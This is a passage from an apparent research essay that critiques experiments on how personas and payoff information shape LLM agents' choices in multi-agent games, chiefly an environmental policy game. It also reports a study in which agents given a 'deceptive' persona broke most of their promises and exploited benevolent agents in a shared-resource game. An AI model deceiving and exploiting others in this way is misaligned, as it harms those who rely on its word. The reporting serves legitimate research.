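Some critics accept that identity matters but reject treating it as one more payoff. *Akerlof and Kranton on identity* (2012), for example, agrees that narrow economic rationality misses the influence of norms but finds "identity utilities" an inadequate remedy.

Much of the argument comes from Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977), which distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill, your concern is sympathy, and helping to stop it makes you better off. If it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, your concern is commitment. An identity term in the payoffs can easily represent sympathy, but commitment is harder to represent because it separates what people choose from what is good for them. Sen objects to using a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests,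 welfare, moral views and actual behaviour, and proposes also ranking the orderings themselves. An industrialist could then rank the preferences of a responsible manufacturer above the profit-seeking preferences they usually act on.

Binmore answers that commitment, too, belongs in the payoffs. A payoff need not measure welfare, so it can include whatever leads someone to act. This addresses part of Sen's objection. But in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) also argues that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others.

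In one of Sen's examples, a guest declines the last apple in a bowl but takes one when there are two. If the only outcomes are "apple" and "no apple", no fixed ranking explains both choices. The analyst can keep a fixed ranking by treating "taking the last apple" as a separate outcome. This is reasonable, since manners do make it a different act, but the analyst then needs to know which descriptions matter to the guest before predicting what the guest will do.

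Rules and identity terms can also lead to different behaviour. An Industrialist with an identity term of 16 produces cleanly in the debt crisis but pollutes once the gain from polluting exceeds 16, whereas one that follows the rule "never pollute" produces cleanly however high the gain. An experimenter can therefore raise the profit from polluting and see whether the agent starts to pollute. No experiment can rule out an identity term larger than every profit tested, but if a hundredfold increase in profit has no effect, a policymaker cannot use the term to work out what fine or subsidy would be effective.

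Passing such a test wouldn't by itself show commitment in Sen's sense. *Identity Commitment and Morality* (2016) defends a version of Sen's critique that requires a self capable of rational reflection and critical assessment. A single choice between two options is little evidence that an LLM agent has such a self.

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen described rule-following more generally as a "logic of appropriateness", in contrast to a logic of consequences. People who follow the first logic ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does there. They match a rule to the circumstances and need not compare outcomes.

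Some LLM agents work almost literally this way. Concordia, a simulation library that Google DeepMind released in 2023, came with agents that answer March and Olsen's three questions before acting. Manoranjan and Gaikwad similarly give the agent a role and a situation in the prompt, then ask for an action. If their agents do choose this way, a new story can change their behaviour by invoking a different rule while every payoff stays the same, which a fixed identity term doesn't predict.

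### What "we" should do

Team reasoning is a different challenge to equilibrium analysis. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued that people sometimes ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the others will do?" A team reasoner looks for the combination of actions that is best for the group and then does its part.

The Hi-Lo game shows what this adds. Two players choose High or Low without communicating, and receive the following payoffs.

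| | Other player chooses High | Other player chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose High | 10 each | 0 each |
| You choose Low | 0 each | 1 each |

Both players choosing Low is a Nash equilibrium, even though High seems the obvious choice. If you expect the other player to choose Low, then Low is your best response. High is your better choice if you think the probability that the other player will choose it is more than 1 in 11. But a rational opponent will choose High only if they expect you to, and their expectation depends in turn on what they think you expect. Best-response reasoning alone therefore never settles which option to choose. Team reasoners compare the outcomes for the pair, see that 10 each is best, and choose High.

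Adding concern for others to the payoffs doesn't solve the problem in Hi-Lo. If both players care about the total, the two equilibria are worth 20 and 2 instead of 10 and 1, but the players still face the same problem. In Lehtinen's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Players who care about the total therefore do better by cooperating whatever the other does, since cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other cooperates and from 4 to 5 if the other defects. A change in payoffs can thus lead to the same choices as team reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in Hi-Lo.

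Choosing High doesn't prove that a player used team reasoning, however. A player who assumes the other picks at random expects 5 from High and 0.5 from Low, and so chooses High for purely individual reasons. Analysts can also add a rule that players select the equilibrium that is best for everyone. This gives the right answer but doesn't explain why an individual would follow the rule.

Bacharach and Sugden differ on what makes people reason as a team. For Bacharach, it depends on framing, meaning whether the situation leads people to think of themselves as a group. Sugden puts more weight on assurance that the others are reasoning in the same way. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's personas provide little group framing or assurance, because each describes a separate stakeholder with its own concerns.

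Team reasoning would not necessarily favour the environment either. The Industrialist gets 15.0 in the Tragedy of the Commons and 3.0 in the Green Transition, so a team that wanted the highest total would prefer the Green Transition only if the other three players together gained more than 12 from it. A team that gave priority to clean air might prefer it anyway, but the analyst would have to specify that aim.

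### The prediction-and-rewording test

An analyst who chooses a new identity term after every decision can explain anything. If the Industrialist produces cleanly, the term must have exceeded the gain from polluting, and if it pollutes, the term must have been smaller. The reply to the critics has content only if the identity term passes two tests:

1. A single term, estimated from an agent's choices in some games, predicts the same agent's choices in games with different payoffs.
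2. The term stays the same when the experimenter rewords a game without changing the role, the available actions or the payoffs.

Suppose an experimenter tests the Industrialist on all eight combinations of the other agents' actions. It produces cleanly when the gain from polluting is 11.5 or less and pollutes when the gain is 12.5 or more, so its identity term lies between those values. The experimenter then raises every payoff from polluting by 3. The Industrialist should now produce cleanly only when it faces both regulation and green consumers, because the gain is then 11.5 without a campaign and 9.5 with one. An agent that follows the rule "produce cleanly when the government regulates" would produce cleanly in all four cases with regulation, both before and after the change.

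Real agents are less consistent, so the experimenter should estimate probabilities. Adding an identity term I to the logit formula gives

P(clean) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(I − gain))),

where λ is again the agent's sensitivity to payoffs. I is then the gain at which the agent produces cleanly half the time. The fitted formula should predict new choices better than the stated payoffs with noise alone, and better than a simple rule such as "always choose the environmental option". Games in which clean production is also the most profitable action can't separate these explanations, because they all favour the same choice.

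Equilibrium predictions need to be tested on games other than those used to measure preferences. Lehtinen points out that an experimenter who assumes equilibrium play to measure preferences can't use the same results to test whether people play equilibria. Binmore similarly argues that, in theories where people care about others' payoffs, a utility function fitted to one game should predict behaviour in later games and in different ones.

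Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma show why counting identity and norms in the payoffs is demanding. Binmore and Shaked report in *Experimental Economics* that slightly fewer than half of inexperienced players defect in one-round games, but about 90% defect after around ten trials. They criticize Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion, which holds that people dislike having either less or more than others. Fehr and Schmidt's *On Inequity Aversion* (2009) rejects the criticism as unsubstantiated.

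The rise in defection is evidence against a fixed bonus for cooperating that is large enough to make cooperation dominant, but it doesn't rule out every kind of fixed preference. In Lehtinen's prisoner's dilemma, a defector facing a cooperator finishes 3 points ahead. A player who loses more than a third of a point in satisfaction for each point of that lead will cooperate with a cooperator but defect against a defector. Such players may defect more often with experience only because they learn that others defect. To tell changing beliefs from changing preferences, experimenters have to ask players what they expect or tell them what the others have done.

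The rewording test needs similar care, because some changes of wording alter the role itself. Akerlof and Kranton expect advertising and political rhetoric to change people's identities and the prescriptions attached to them, so their theory allows the identity term to change after a persuasive campaign. One of Manoranjan and Gaikwad's prompt variants renames the Industrialist "Business Leader" and keeps its description, which should leave the term almost unchanged. Another turns the role into a profit-maximising executive who sees regulation as a threat, which could reasonably reduce the term. Before seeing the results, the experimenter has to decide which changes count as mere rewording.

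The size of an identity term, like that of λ, depends on the payoff units. If every payoff grows tenfold, an agent that thinks of points as arbitrary should have an identity term ten times as large. An agent that thinks of points as money should instead give up its principles more readily. Experimenters can reduce this ambiguity by stating payoffs in dollars or tonnes of emissions.

The same tests apply to the alternatives to payoff maximisation. March and Olsen's approach can explain any choice if the analyst names the appropriate rule afterwards, and so can team reasoning if the analyst decides afterwards who belonged to the team. Supporters of either approach need to specify the rule or the team in advance, then predict choices in games they didn't use to find it.

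## Experiments that assign agents a role

An experimenter can test whether a role changes an agent's choices by giving the same game to agents with and without that role. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (FAccT 2026) did this with the environmental policy game. The two groups chose differently, but the experiment doesn't show that the role caused the difference, because the agents without the role also received different instructions.

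### The persona and payoff experiment

The experiment had four conditions. Agents either had a persona or didn't, and they either saw the payoffs for all 16 action profiles or had to infer them from the story. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B played the game. All four are small open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model played every scenario five times in each condition, giving it 205 runs per condition on the 41 Green-dominant scenarios and 60 on the 12 Tragedy-dominant ones.

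The table shows how often the four agents' choices formed a Nash equilibrium.

| Scenarios | Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy-dominant | Qwen-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Tragedy-dominant | Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Tragedy-dominant | Llama-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
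| Tragedy-dominant | Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Green-dominant | Qwen-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Green-dominant | Qwen-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Green-dominant | Llama-8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Green-dominant | Mistral-7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

In the Tragedy-dominant scenarios with visible payoffs, Qwen-32B reached equilibrium in 0 of 60 runs with personas and 54 of 60 without them. Qwen-7B reached it in 0 runs with personas and 39 without. Llama and Mistral did not reach equilibrium in any condition.

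In the Green-dominant scenarios, removing the personas had the opposite effect. With visible payoffs, Qwen-32B's rate fell from 74.6% to 16.6%, and the other three models' rates fell too. Among Qwen-32B agents without personas, showing the payoffs lowered the rate from 96.1% to 16.6%. Manoranjan and Gaikwad emphasise this larger drop, but they attribute it to removing personas and showing payoffs together, when it measures only the effect of showing payoffs.

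Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress payoff-aligned behaviour and steer agents toward the Green Transition. They advise developers to document such design choices and not to present the outputs as neutral simulations. They doubt equilibrium analysis because its assumptions "may not hold" when identity shapes behaviour as much as incentives do. Instead, they suggest deliberative approaches that explicitly account for identity, framing and disagreement about values.

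The advice about documentation follows from the table, because a simulation whose rates can change from 0% to 90% when the prompt changes is not a neutral forecast. Whether the table also casts doubt on equilibrium analysis depends on why the rates changed.

### Whether agents without personas followed the payoffs

In all four models, agents with visible payoffs reached equilibrium more often with personas than without them across the 53 scenarios. Qwen-32B agents did so in 153 of 265 runs with personas and 88 without. The overall rate depends on the mix of scenarios, and the Green Transition is an equilibrium in 41 of the 53. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents with personas reached equilibrium mainly where the environmental actions led to one, but not the broader claim that personas and payoffs generally conflict.

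Four agents that always chose the environmental action, without looking at the payoffs, would reach the equilibrium in 100% of the Green-dominant scenarios and 0% of the Tragedy-dominant ones. Llama came close to that pattern in every condition. It missed the Tragedy equilibrium even without a persona, so a persona can't explain that failure.

One possible explanation is post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour toward its users. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), which examines why LLM agents cooperate so much in simulations, argues that post-training disposes a model to cooperate as an assistant but does not make it sensitive to consequences within a simulation. Such a model might favour clean production whether or not its prompt assigns it the role of industrialist.

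The same check casts doubt on whether Qwen-32B followed the payoffs. Without personas and with visible payoffs, it scored 16.6% in the Green-dominant scenarios and 90.0% in the Tragedy-dominant ones. Agents that ignored the payoffs would score almost as well, 17% and 83%, if they ended in the Green Transition in 17% of runs and the Tragedy of the Commons in the rest. If those are the only two equilibria reached, the two scores of a group that plays the same way in every scenario can't add up to more than 100%. Qwen-32B's scores add up to 106.6% and Qwen-7B's to 118%, so there is more evidence that Qwen-7B was sensitive to the scenario.

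Qwen-32B's agents may have taken their payoffs into account but missed the green equilibrium because they wrongly expected the others to refuse the environmental action. The prompt may also have led the model to associate a "strategic game" with uncooperative play. The equilibrium rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Two changes in one prompt

Agents without personas received a prompt that called each of them a player in a strategic game and told them to choose an action based on the payoff information provided. It also described both actions in the same words: "Choose option that is a best response to others' expected actions (Nash equilibrium)." The structural labels, such as Industrialist and Citizen, appeared in both conditions.

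Removing a persona therefore meant adding an instruction to play the equilibrium. Qwen-32B's increase from 0 to 54 equilibria could have come from the missing persona, the added instruction or both. In the hidden-payoff condition, the instruction told agents to use payoff information they didn't have, which may be why it made so little difference there.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad's interpretation gets some support from their appendix, which says that agents in the visible-payoff condition were instructed to identify a Nash equilibrium. If agents with personas also received that instruction, they failed to follow it, which makes the persona a more plausible cause. But they still lacked the second instruction that agents without personas received in place of a persona.

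Direct advice can have a large effect by itself. *Beyond Vibe Decision Theory*, which compared the framing of a game with explicit strategic instructions, found that cooperative influence could shift cooperation by up to 34% in competitive contexts. An experiment on personas should therefore hold the instructions constant when comparing a persona with a neutral description. It needs at least four prompts: the persona with and without an instruction to maximise payoffs, and the neutral description with and without the same instruction.

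Manoranjan and Gaikwad came close to running the first of these. For a separate test of wording, they wrote seven versions of the personas, one of which told the agents to maximise their payoffs. An equilibrium rate for that version would help to separate the effect of the role from the effect of the instruction, but they report only how many different outcomes the seven versions produced.

Each scenario led to an average of 2.2 to 2.4 distinct types of outcome across its seven versions, depending on the model, and some scenarios led to as many as five. Some of this variation may come from random sampling, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Manoranjan and Gaikwad argue that the variation reflects the wording, citing a statistical test that found no significant difference between models (p = 0.27). That test only checks whether some models vary more than others.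 To attribute the variation to the wording, they would have to compare it with the variation across repeated runs of a single version.

### One score for four agents

A run counts as an equilibrium only if all four agents' choices together form one, so the score exaggerates changes in individual behaviour. If the agents were independent and equally reliable, Qwen-32B's fall from 74.6% to 16.6% in the Green-dominant scenarios would require each agent's rate of equilibrium choices to fall only from about 93% to 64%.

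One agent whose role conflicts with its payoffs can reduce the score to zero. In a Tragedy-dominant scenario, the Industrialist, the Government and the Citizen might always follow their payoffs while the Activist always campaigns, even when its best response is to save its resources. The group would then never reach equilibrium, although three of its four agents behave as the theory predicts. This could realistically happen because the Activist's persona includes a warning that silence risks losing momentum.

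In one run, a Qwen-7B Industrialist with a persona and visible payoffs chose to pollute in a Tragedy-dominant scenario. Its published rationale was that there was no regulation and citizens wanted cheap goods. Qwen-7B never reached equilibrium in that condition, so at least one of the other three agents must have departed from the Tragedy profile. The run therefore counts as a failure for the whole group, even though the persona didn't override this Industrialist's incentives.

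The rate at which whole groups reach equilibrium can't show whether an agent assigned the Industrialist role refuses a dominant action. Binmore's procedure, in which the experimenter tells each player the others' actions and asks for its choice, would show this.

The group score also makes one of the main findings less informative. Manoranjan and Gaikwad report that more than 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were Green Transitions, and interpret this as an effect on equilibrium selection. But no scenario offered both a green and a tragic equilibrium, so the result doesn't show agents choosing one over the other. The percentage is high mostly because agents with personas rarely reached an equilibrium in the Tragedy-dominant scenarios. They reached only 4 there, compared with 1,531 in the Green-dominant scenarios (99.7% of the total).

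### Problems in the reported counts

Several of the published figures are inconsistent. According to the text, 88.6% of Qwen-32B's equilibria were Tragedies of the Commons when agents had no personas and payoffs were visible. The counts by scenario type are 34 equilibria in the Green-dominant scenarios and 54 in the Tragedy-dominant ones, 88 in all. The Tragedy profile is an equilibrium only in the Tragedy-dominant scenarios, so its share can be at most 54 of 88, or 61%. A share of 88.6% would require 78 such outcomes, but Qwen-32B played only 60 runs in which they were possible.

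The text reports a Tragedy share of 39.6% for Qwen-7B, but the counts imply at most 39 of 147, or 27%. The two Qwen models combined have 93 of 235, or 39.6%, so the reported figure may be a pooled result with the wrong label. These corrections don't change the direction of the effect, because the Qwen models reached almost no equilibria in Tragedy-dominant scenarios under the other conditions.

When payoffs were hidden in the Tragedy-dominant runs, the four models together produced 98 all-green outcomes in 240 runs with personas and 49 in 240 without. When payoffs were visible, they produced none in either condition. Taken literally, these counts mean that showing the payoffs had a large effect on agents with personas. They stopped making the Green Transition together but didn't reach the Tragedy equilibrium, so their runs must have ended among the 14 unnamed profiles.

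That would count against the claim that identity overrides incentives, but the zeros may be a recording error. The same breakdown lists no Tragedy outcomes for Qwen-32B without personas, despite its 54 equilibria. Either those equilibria were all unnamed profiles, which would contradict the text, or the program didn't classify outcomes correctly when payoffs were visible. The agents' individual choices would show which explanation is right.

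The statistical tests also overstate the evidence. They treat the 60 runs in a Tragedy-dominant cell as separate observations, but these are five repeats of 12 scenarios at a low temperature, which makes a model's answers vary less. Repeats of one scenario will often give the same answer, so the independent evidence is closer to 12 observations than 60. A jump from 0% to 90% is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it comes from a dozen invented scenarios, and Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge that the estimates should be confirmed on a larger set.

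### Reasons and conflicts of interest

The agents' rationales offer some clues about how they chose. In a Green-dominant scenario, a Llama Industrialist without a persona chose clean production, noting that it had a higher maximum payoff than polluting (12.0 against 1.0) and a higher average (10.1 against −1.8). A simple average assumes that every combination of the others' actions is equally likely, which is a way of choosing under uncertainty but doesn't identify an equilibrium.

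In the debt crisis, the same method would favour polluting, which has an average payoff of 12.25, compared with 1.06 for clean production. If Llama's Industrialist always used this method when shown the payoffs, it would choose correctly there, and the group's failure would have to come from the other roles.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad counted keywords across all the rationales. They found "strategic" keywords only for Qwen-32B without personas and with visible payoffs, at 347 per 1,000 rationales, and treat this as a sign of the mechanism that overcomes role bias. But the prompt for that condition mentions a strategic game, best responses and Nash equilibrium, so the model may have repeated its instructions. Llama and Mistral also used many game-theoretic words when they saw the payoffs, but never reached the Tragedy equilibrium.

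The name "Tragedy of the Commons" also fits the debt crisis poorly. In Hardin's story, all the users of a shared resource would be better off if they all held back. In the debt crisis, the Industrialist would lose 12 points if everyone cooperated, so it has no reason to prefer that to the Tragedy unless it cares about something the payoff table leaves out. This is a conflict of interest, and discussing everyone's payoffs wouldn't remove it. The other players would have to compensate the Industrialist, change the rules or persuade it to value something else.

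So when an Industrialist with a persona chooses clean production in this game, it is making a sacrifice rather than solving a shared problem that equilibrium analysis overlooks.

The experiment is a good reason not to predict these particular agents' choices from the stated payoffs, but a much weaker reason to prefer a deliberative model. Manoranjan and Gaikwad didn't let the agents deliberate, and a persona that changes a single private choice might change a discussion just as much.

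### Group labels and real costs

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Later experiments use different games but help show which parts of the effect persist.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested a minimal form of identity on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each agent belonged to a group with an arbitrary name, such as Blue or Gold, and divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The agent could keep no points for itself in one version, but in the other it could keep as many as it liked, so giving points away left it with fewer.

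When giving was free, the group label alone had a large effect. Among the 12 OpenAI models with a clear effect, it widened the gap between what an agent gave its own side and what it gave the other by a median of about 6 points. When agents could keep points instead of giving them away, the median fell to about 2. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the effect fell from 9.57 points to 2.25. Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no effect in either version.

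The prompt's wording explains part of the difference, because the free version told agents that they would receive nothing either way. For GPT-4.1 mini, deleting that sentence reduced the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to 25%, and adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero. Chen concludes that models tend to act out their group membership when doing so is free, and largely stop when they would have to give up points.

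This counts against a general rule that identity overrides incentives, but it doesn't show that newer models maximise their stated payoffs. The test was a single decision with no later rounds, so sharing couldn't earn the agent anything, and an agent that cared only about its own points would keep all ten. Most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points when they had no history with the others, and no more than 2.8 after ten rounds in which they had seen members share points.

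The agents had learned a norm from the others' behaviour. When Chen wrote artificial histories in which an agent's own group favoured the other side, all 15 OpenAI models did the same. GPT-6 Astra, which had divided points evenly between the groups after live rounds, responded strongly to an artificial history of polarised groups. A fixed identity term for belonging to Blue can't explain these reversals, so an analyst would need a term that depends on what the group does, or a rule such as "do what your group does".

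Arbitrary labels such as "Blue" are a weak test of stakeholder roles because they don't imply any interests to protect. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) used more meaningful labels in a shared-resource game where the leader, a king, moves last and can take as much as he likes of what the peasants leave. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" made no meaningful difference. GPT-4o-mini exhausted the resource within about one round in all five runs, with the leader taking 98.3%. GPT-4o preserved it for 12 rounds in all five runs, with the leader taking 30.0%. Five runs per condition are too few to rule out a small effect of the labels, but the difference between the two models is far larger than any such effect.

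### Personas that prescribe behaviour

Personas have much stronger effects when they tell the agent how to behave. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave copies of Gemma-3-12B one of three personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Neutral agents had no motive except to maximise their payoffs, benevolent agents were told not to deceive or exploit others, and deceptive agents were told to mislead others for their own benefit. The agents didn't know that each game lasted 30 rounds, and random errors reversed one in ten of their intended actions.

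The deceptive agents defected in nearly every round and broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. They earned less than neutral and benevolent agents, whichever of the three types they played against. Against neutral opponents, for example, they averaged 1.69 points a round, compared with 2.33 for neutral agents and 2.34 for benevolent ones. An agent that was trying to benefit itself and learned from its results should have changed its strategy.

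Here a persona did outweigh the agent's incentive to earn more, in a model within the size range that Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested. The persona didn't necessarily move the agents away from equilibrium. If both players always defect, regardless of what the other does, neither can gain by cooperating alone, so permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Two deceptive agents can therefore be close to an equilibrium while earning less than two neutral agents who sometimes cooperate.

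The same persona was very profitable in a different game, in which a group of four agents had to maintain a shared resource. When the agents could exchange messages, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 points a round, while the others earned 1.38 each. The benevolent agents couldn't exclude the deceiver from the benefits of their work. An analyst who knew only that a persona was "deceptive" could predict much of its behaviour but not whether that behaviour would be profitable.

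Newer models also respond to prescriptive personas. *THEATRON* (2026) had several models repeatedly decide whether to trade shares. Without a persona, GPT-5.4-mini held its position in 90.0% of its decisions about Apple shares and 75.1% of its decisions about Tesla shares. Every version of an overconfident persona increased active trading by at least 22.5 percentage points. With that persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought so consistently that five Tesla runs produced the same 102 actions. Neither giving the model an example nor asking it to reason step by step reliably made the personas more stable.

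A persona can change an agent's choices without making them worse. *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* tested personas in chess, where the aim is always to win. A defensive persona matched the neutral agent's move only 17.0% of the time but had the best overall move quality, while an aggressive persona was less accurate than no persona. This is possible because a chess position can have several good moves. In the debt crisis, by contrast, the Industrialist loses at least 6.5 points whenever it chooses clean production.

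A persona can legitimately change what a payoff is worth to an agent. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 gambled very differently when it played a rich person than when it played a poor one. Losing $100 matters more to someone who has little money, so an ordinary economic model would also predict different choices from the same bets. The model may instead have reproduced a stereotype of rich and poor gamblers, and the paper reports that its data can't easily separate the two explanations. Either way, an analyst who valued a dollar equally for both personas would have the wrong payoffs.

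### Model size and measured values

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models respond less to personas. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. On reasoning tests, the effect of personas was largest at 7 billion and close to noise at 14 billion. In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's game, the 32-billion Qwen2.5 model reacted more strongly than the 7-billion one. The tasks differed, and a persona is relevant to choosing for an industrialist but not to solving a mathematics problem.

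Even the layout of a persona can affect how an agent behaves. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) gave agents the same persona content in different formats in a prisoner's dilemma. The format changed how much GPT-5.2 cooperated, and the study repeated the test on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes the formats in a similar experiment as plain text, a fuller description and a table. A table and a paragraph with the same facts give the agent the same identity, so an identity term should have the same value for both, and it fails the rewording test if behaviour differs.

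None of these studies repeats the environmental policy game with a current frontier model, so it is still unknown whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would refuse a dominant action when assigned the Industrialist role. Chen's evidence suggests that a role label alone would have little effect on the newest models when following it lowers their payoff. The trading results make it likely that a persona with specific instructions would still affect their choices.

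Agents' motives can also be based on data from people rather than on the designer's idea of an industrialist. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) took its profiles from an experiment with people. Social value orientation measures how much weight someone gives to other people's outcomes as well as their own. The models played the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let it continue. According to the paper's title, conditioning made the models behave more like the human players than the same models did by default. This method treats a persona as an estimate of someone's payoffs, which an analyst can check against that person's choices.

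## Experiments that change only the wording

An agent that departs from equilibrium may be responding to the story around the game, or it may just be bad at the game. Knowing how well models play without a story makes it easier to tell which.

### How well current models play

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested the strategic skill of models with card games that they could not have memorised. A program generated the rules of each game. Two players held hidden cards and placed bets, and whatever one won, the other lost. The researchers told the models to maximise their expected chips.

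For 27 of the 50 games, the researchers computed an exact equilibrium and had ten models play against it from both seats. The five strongest models broke even, the best possible average result against equilibrium play in such games. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. The researchers also measured regret, the amount a player gives up by not choosing the best available action. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions.

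Zero regret is a slightly weaker condition than equilibrium play. In a card game, an equilibrium strategy often requires randomising, for instance by bluffing now and then, but the strongest models almost always gave the same answer in the same position. This predictability loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent, but an opponent who knew about it could exploit it. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that doing so would gain only about 0.06 chips a deal against the top models. The hardest games were too large to solve, so the result may not extend to them.

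Small models do much worse. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B by giving it payoff tables for zero-sum games and asking for both players' equilibrium probabilities. The model solved named textbook games perfectly. On random tables without names, it solved 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even counting the best of four attempts. Showing it three solved examples lowered its success with two actions from 34% to 10%. Training it on solved games with two or three actions raised its success with five actions to 61%, so training could fix much of the original failure.

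That task is much harder than the Industrialist's choice in the debt crisis, which requires only comparing two numbers in each of eight rows. The harder task also required answers in a strict format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a valid answer only 8% of the time, so its near-zero score is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found that language models often failed to maximise their payoffs even when they had a usable prediction of the other player. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B repeatedly played two-action games against an opponent that chose each action with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activity. A best response to that estimate would have earned more than the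 model's own play in about 95% of games. The same pattern held for the beliefs that the models stated in words. However, the models had to answer with a single letter, and part of the failure came from a preference for particular letters.

Lack of skill does not explain well why the strongest current models choose a dominated action when they have two options and can see the payoffs. It remains a plausible explanation for the small models in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's persona experiment, especially in scenarios where the best response depends on what the others do. The card games also had only two players, with directly opposed interests, and the models were explicitly told to maximise. These games show that a model can find the best action, but not that it will choose that action when playing a government minister.

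### Bare payoffs and realistic stories

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the same games with and without stories. They used a catalogue of AI risks to generate 1,535 scenarios, each with two players and two actions. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The story ranks the outcomes in words. The minister does best by accelerating while the rival holds back and worst by holding back while the rival accelerates, and mutual limits are better for both than an arms race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so accelerating is the dominant action.

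When the researchers removed the stories from 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models' mean equilibrium accuracy was 0.912. With the stories, both players cooperated in 47% of cases on average across 15 models, each playing against a copy of itself. Claude Opus 4.5 and its copy both cooperated in 98% of cases, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, 8% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Most models found the dominant action in the payoff-only games, so inability to recognise it can't explain most of the cooperation in the stories.

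The researchers then kept the stories and added the numerical payoffs. They tested 14 models on the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way but both suffer badly if neither does. Across the models, equilibrium accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points and the rate of socially best choices fell by 10.6 points. Most of the change came from the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models, whose rates of socially best choices fell by 15 to 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o barely changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

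Cobben and colleagues suggest that visible payoffs prompt more self-interested reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the numbers can't change a selfish player's best response, because the story already makes clear how that player ranks the outcomes. But they can matter to a player who cares about others, since that player has to compare how much it loses with how much the other gains. A player who sees numbers may also assume that nothing else counts. A minister in the story can worry about civilian deaths, which the payoffs may leave out.

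Models still responded strategically within stories. In a separate test with six models, the researchers added binding contracts or non-binding messages to the games. In Chicken, each player read that the other would give way, and many models then refused to give way themselves. Crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Refusing was the best response to that assurance, but both players had received it. The agents failed because they wrongly predicted the other player's move, not because they ignored payoffs.

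### Business meetings and friendly compromises

The question of whether LLMs respond more to a game's structure or to its story goes back to Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 on four games in five social contexts, with 300 runs of each combination. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the games were:

- Snowdrift, another name for Chicken.
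- Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and cooperation pays more.
- Prisoner's Delight, where cooperation is the dominant action.

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) compares two of the contexts: a meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. It reports no new experiments. The cooperation rates were reconstructed from the earlier study's published charts, so the figures below are approximate. Each cell gives the rate for business first and friends second.

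| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8.7%, 32.3% | 0%, 98.7% | 3.3%, 91.3% |
| Snowdrift | 13.0%, 34.0% | 0%, 99.0% | 14.0%, 93.0% |
| Stag Hunt | 16.7%, 33.7% | 81.7%, 99.7% | 56.7%, 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19.0%, 43.3% | 100%, 100% | 86.0%, 100% |

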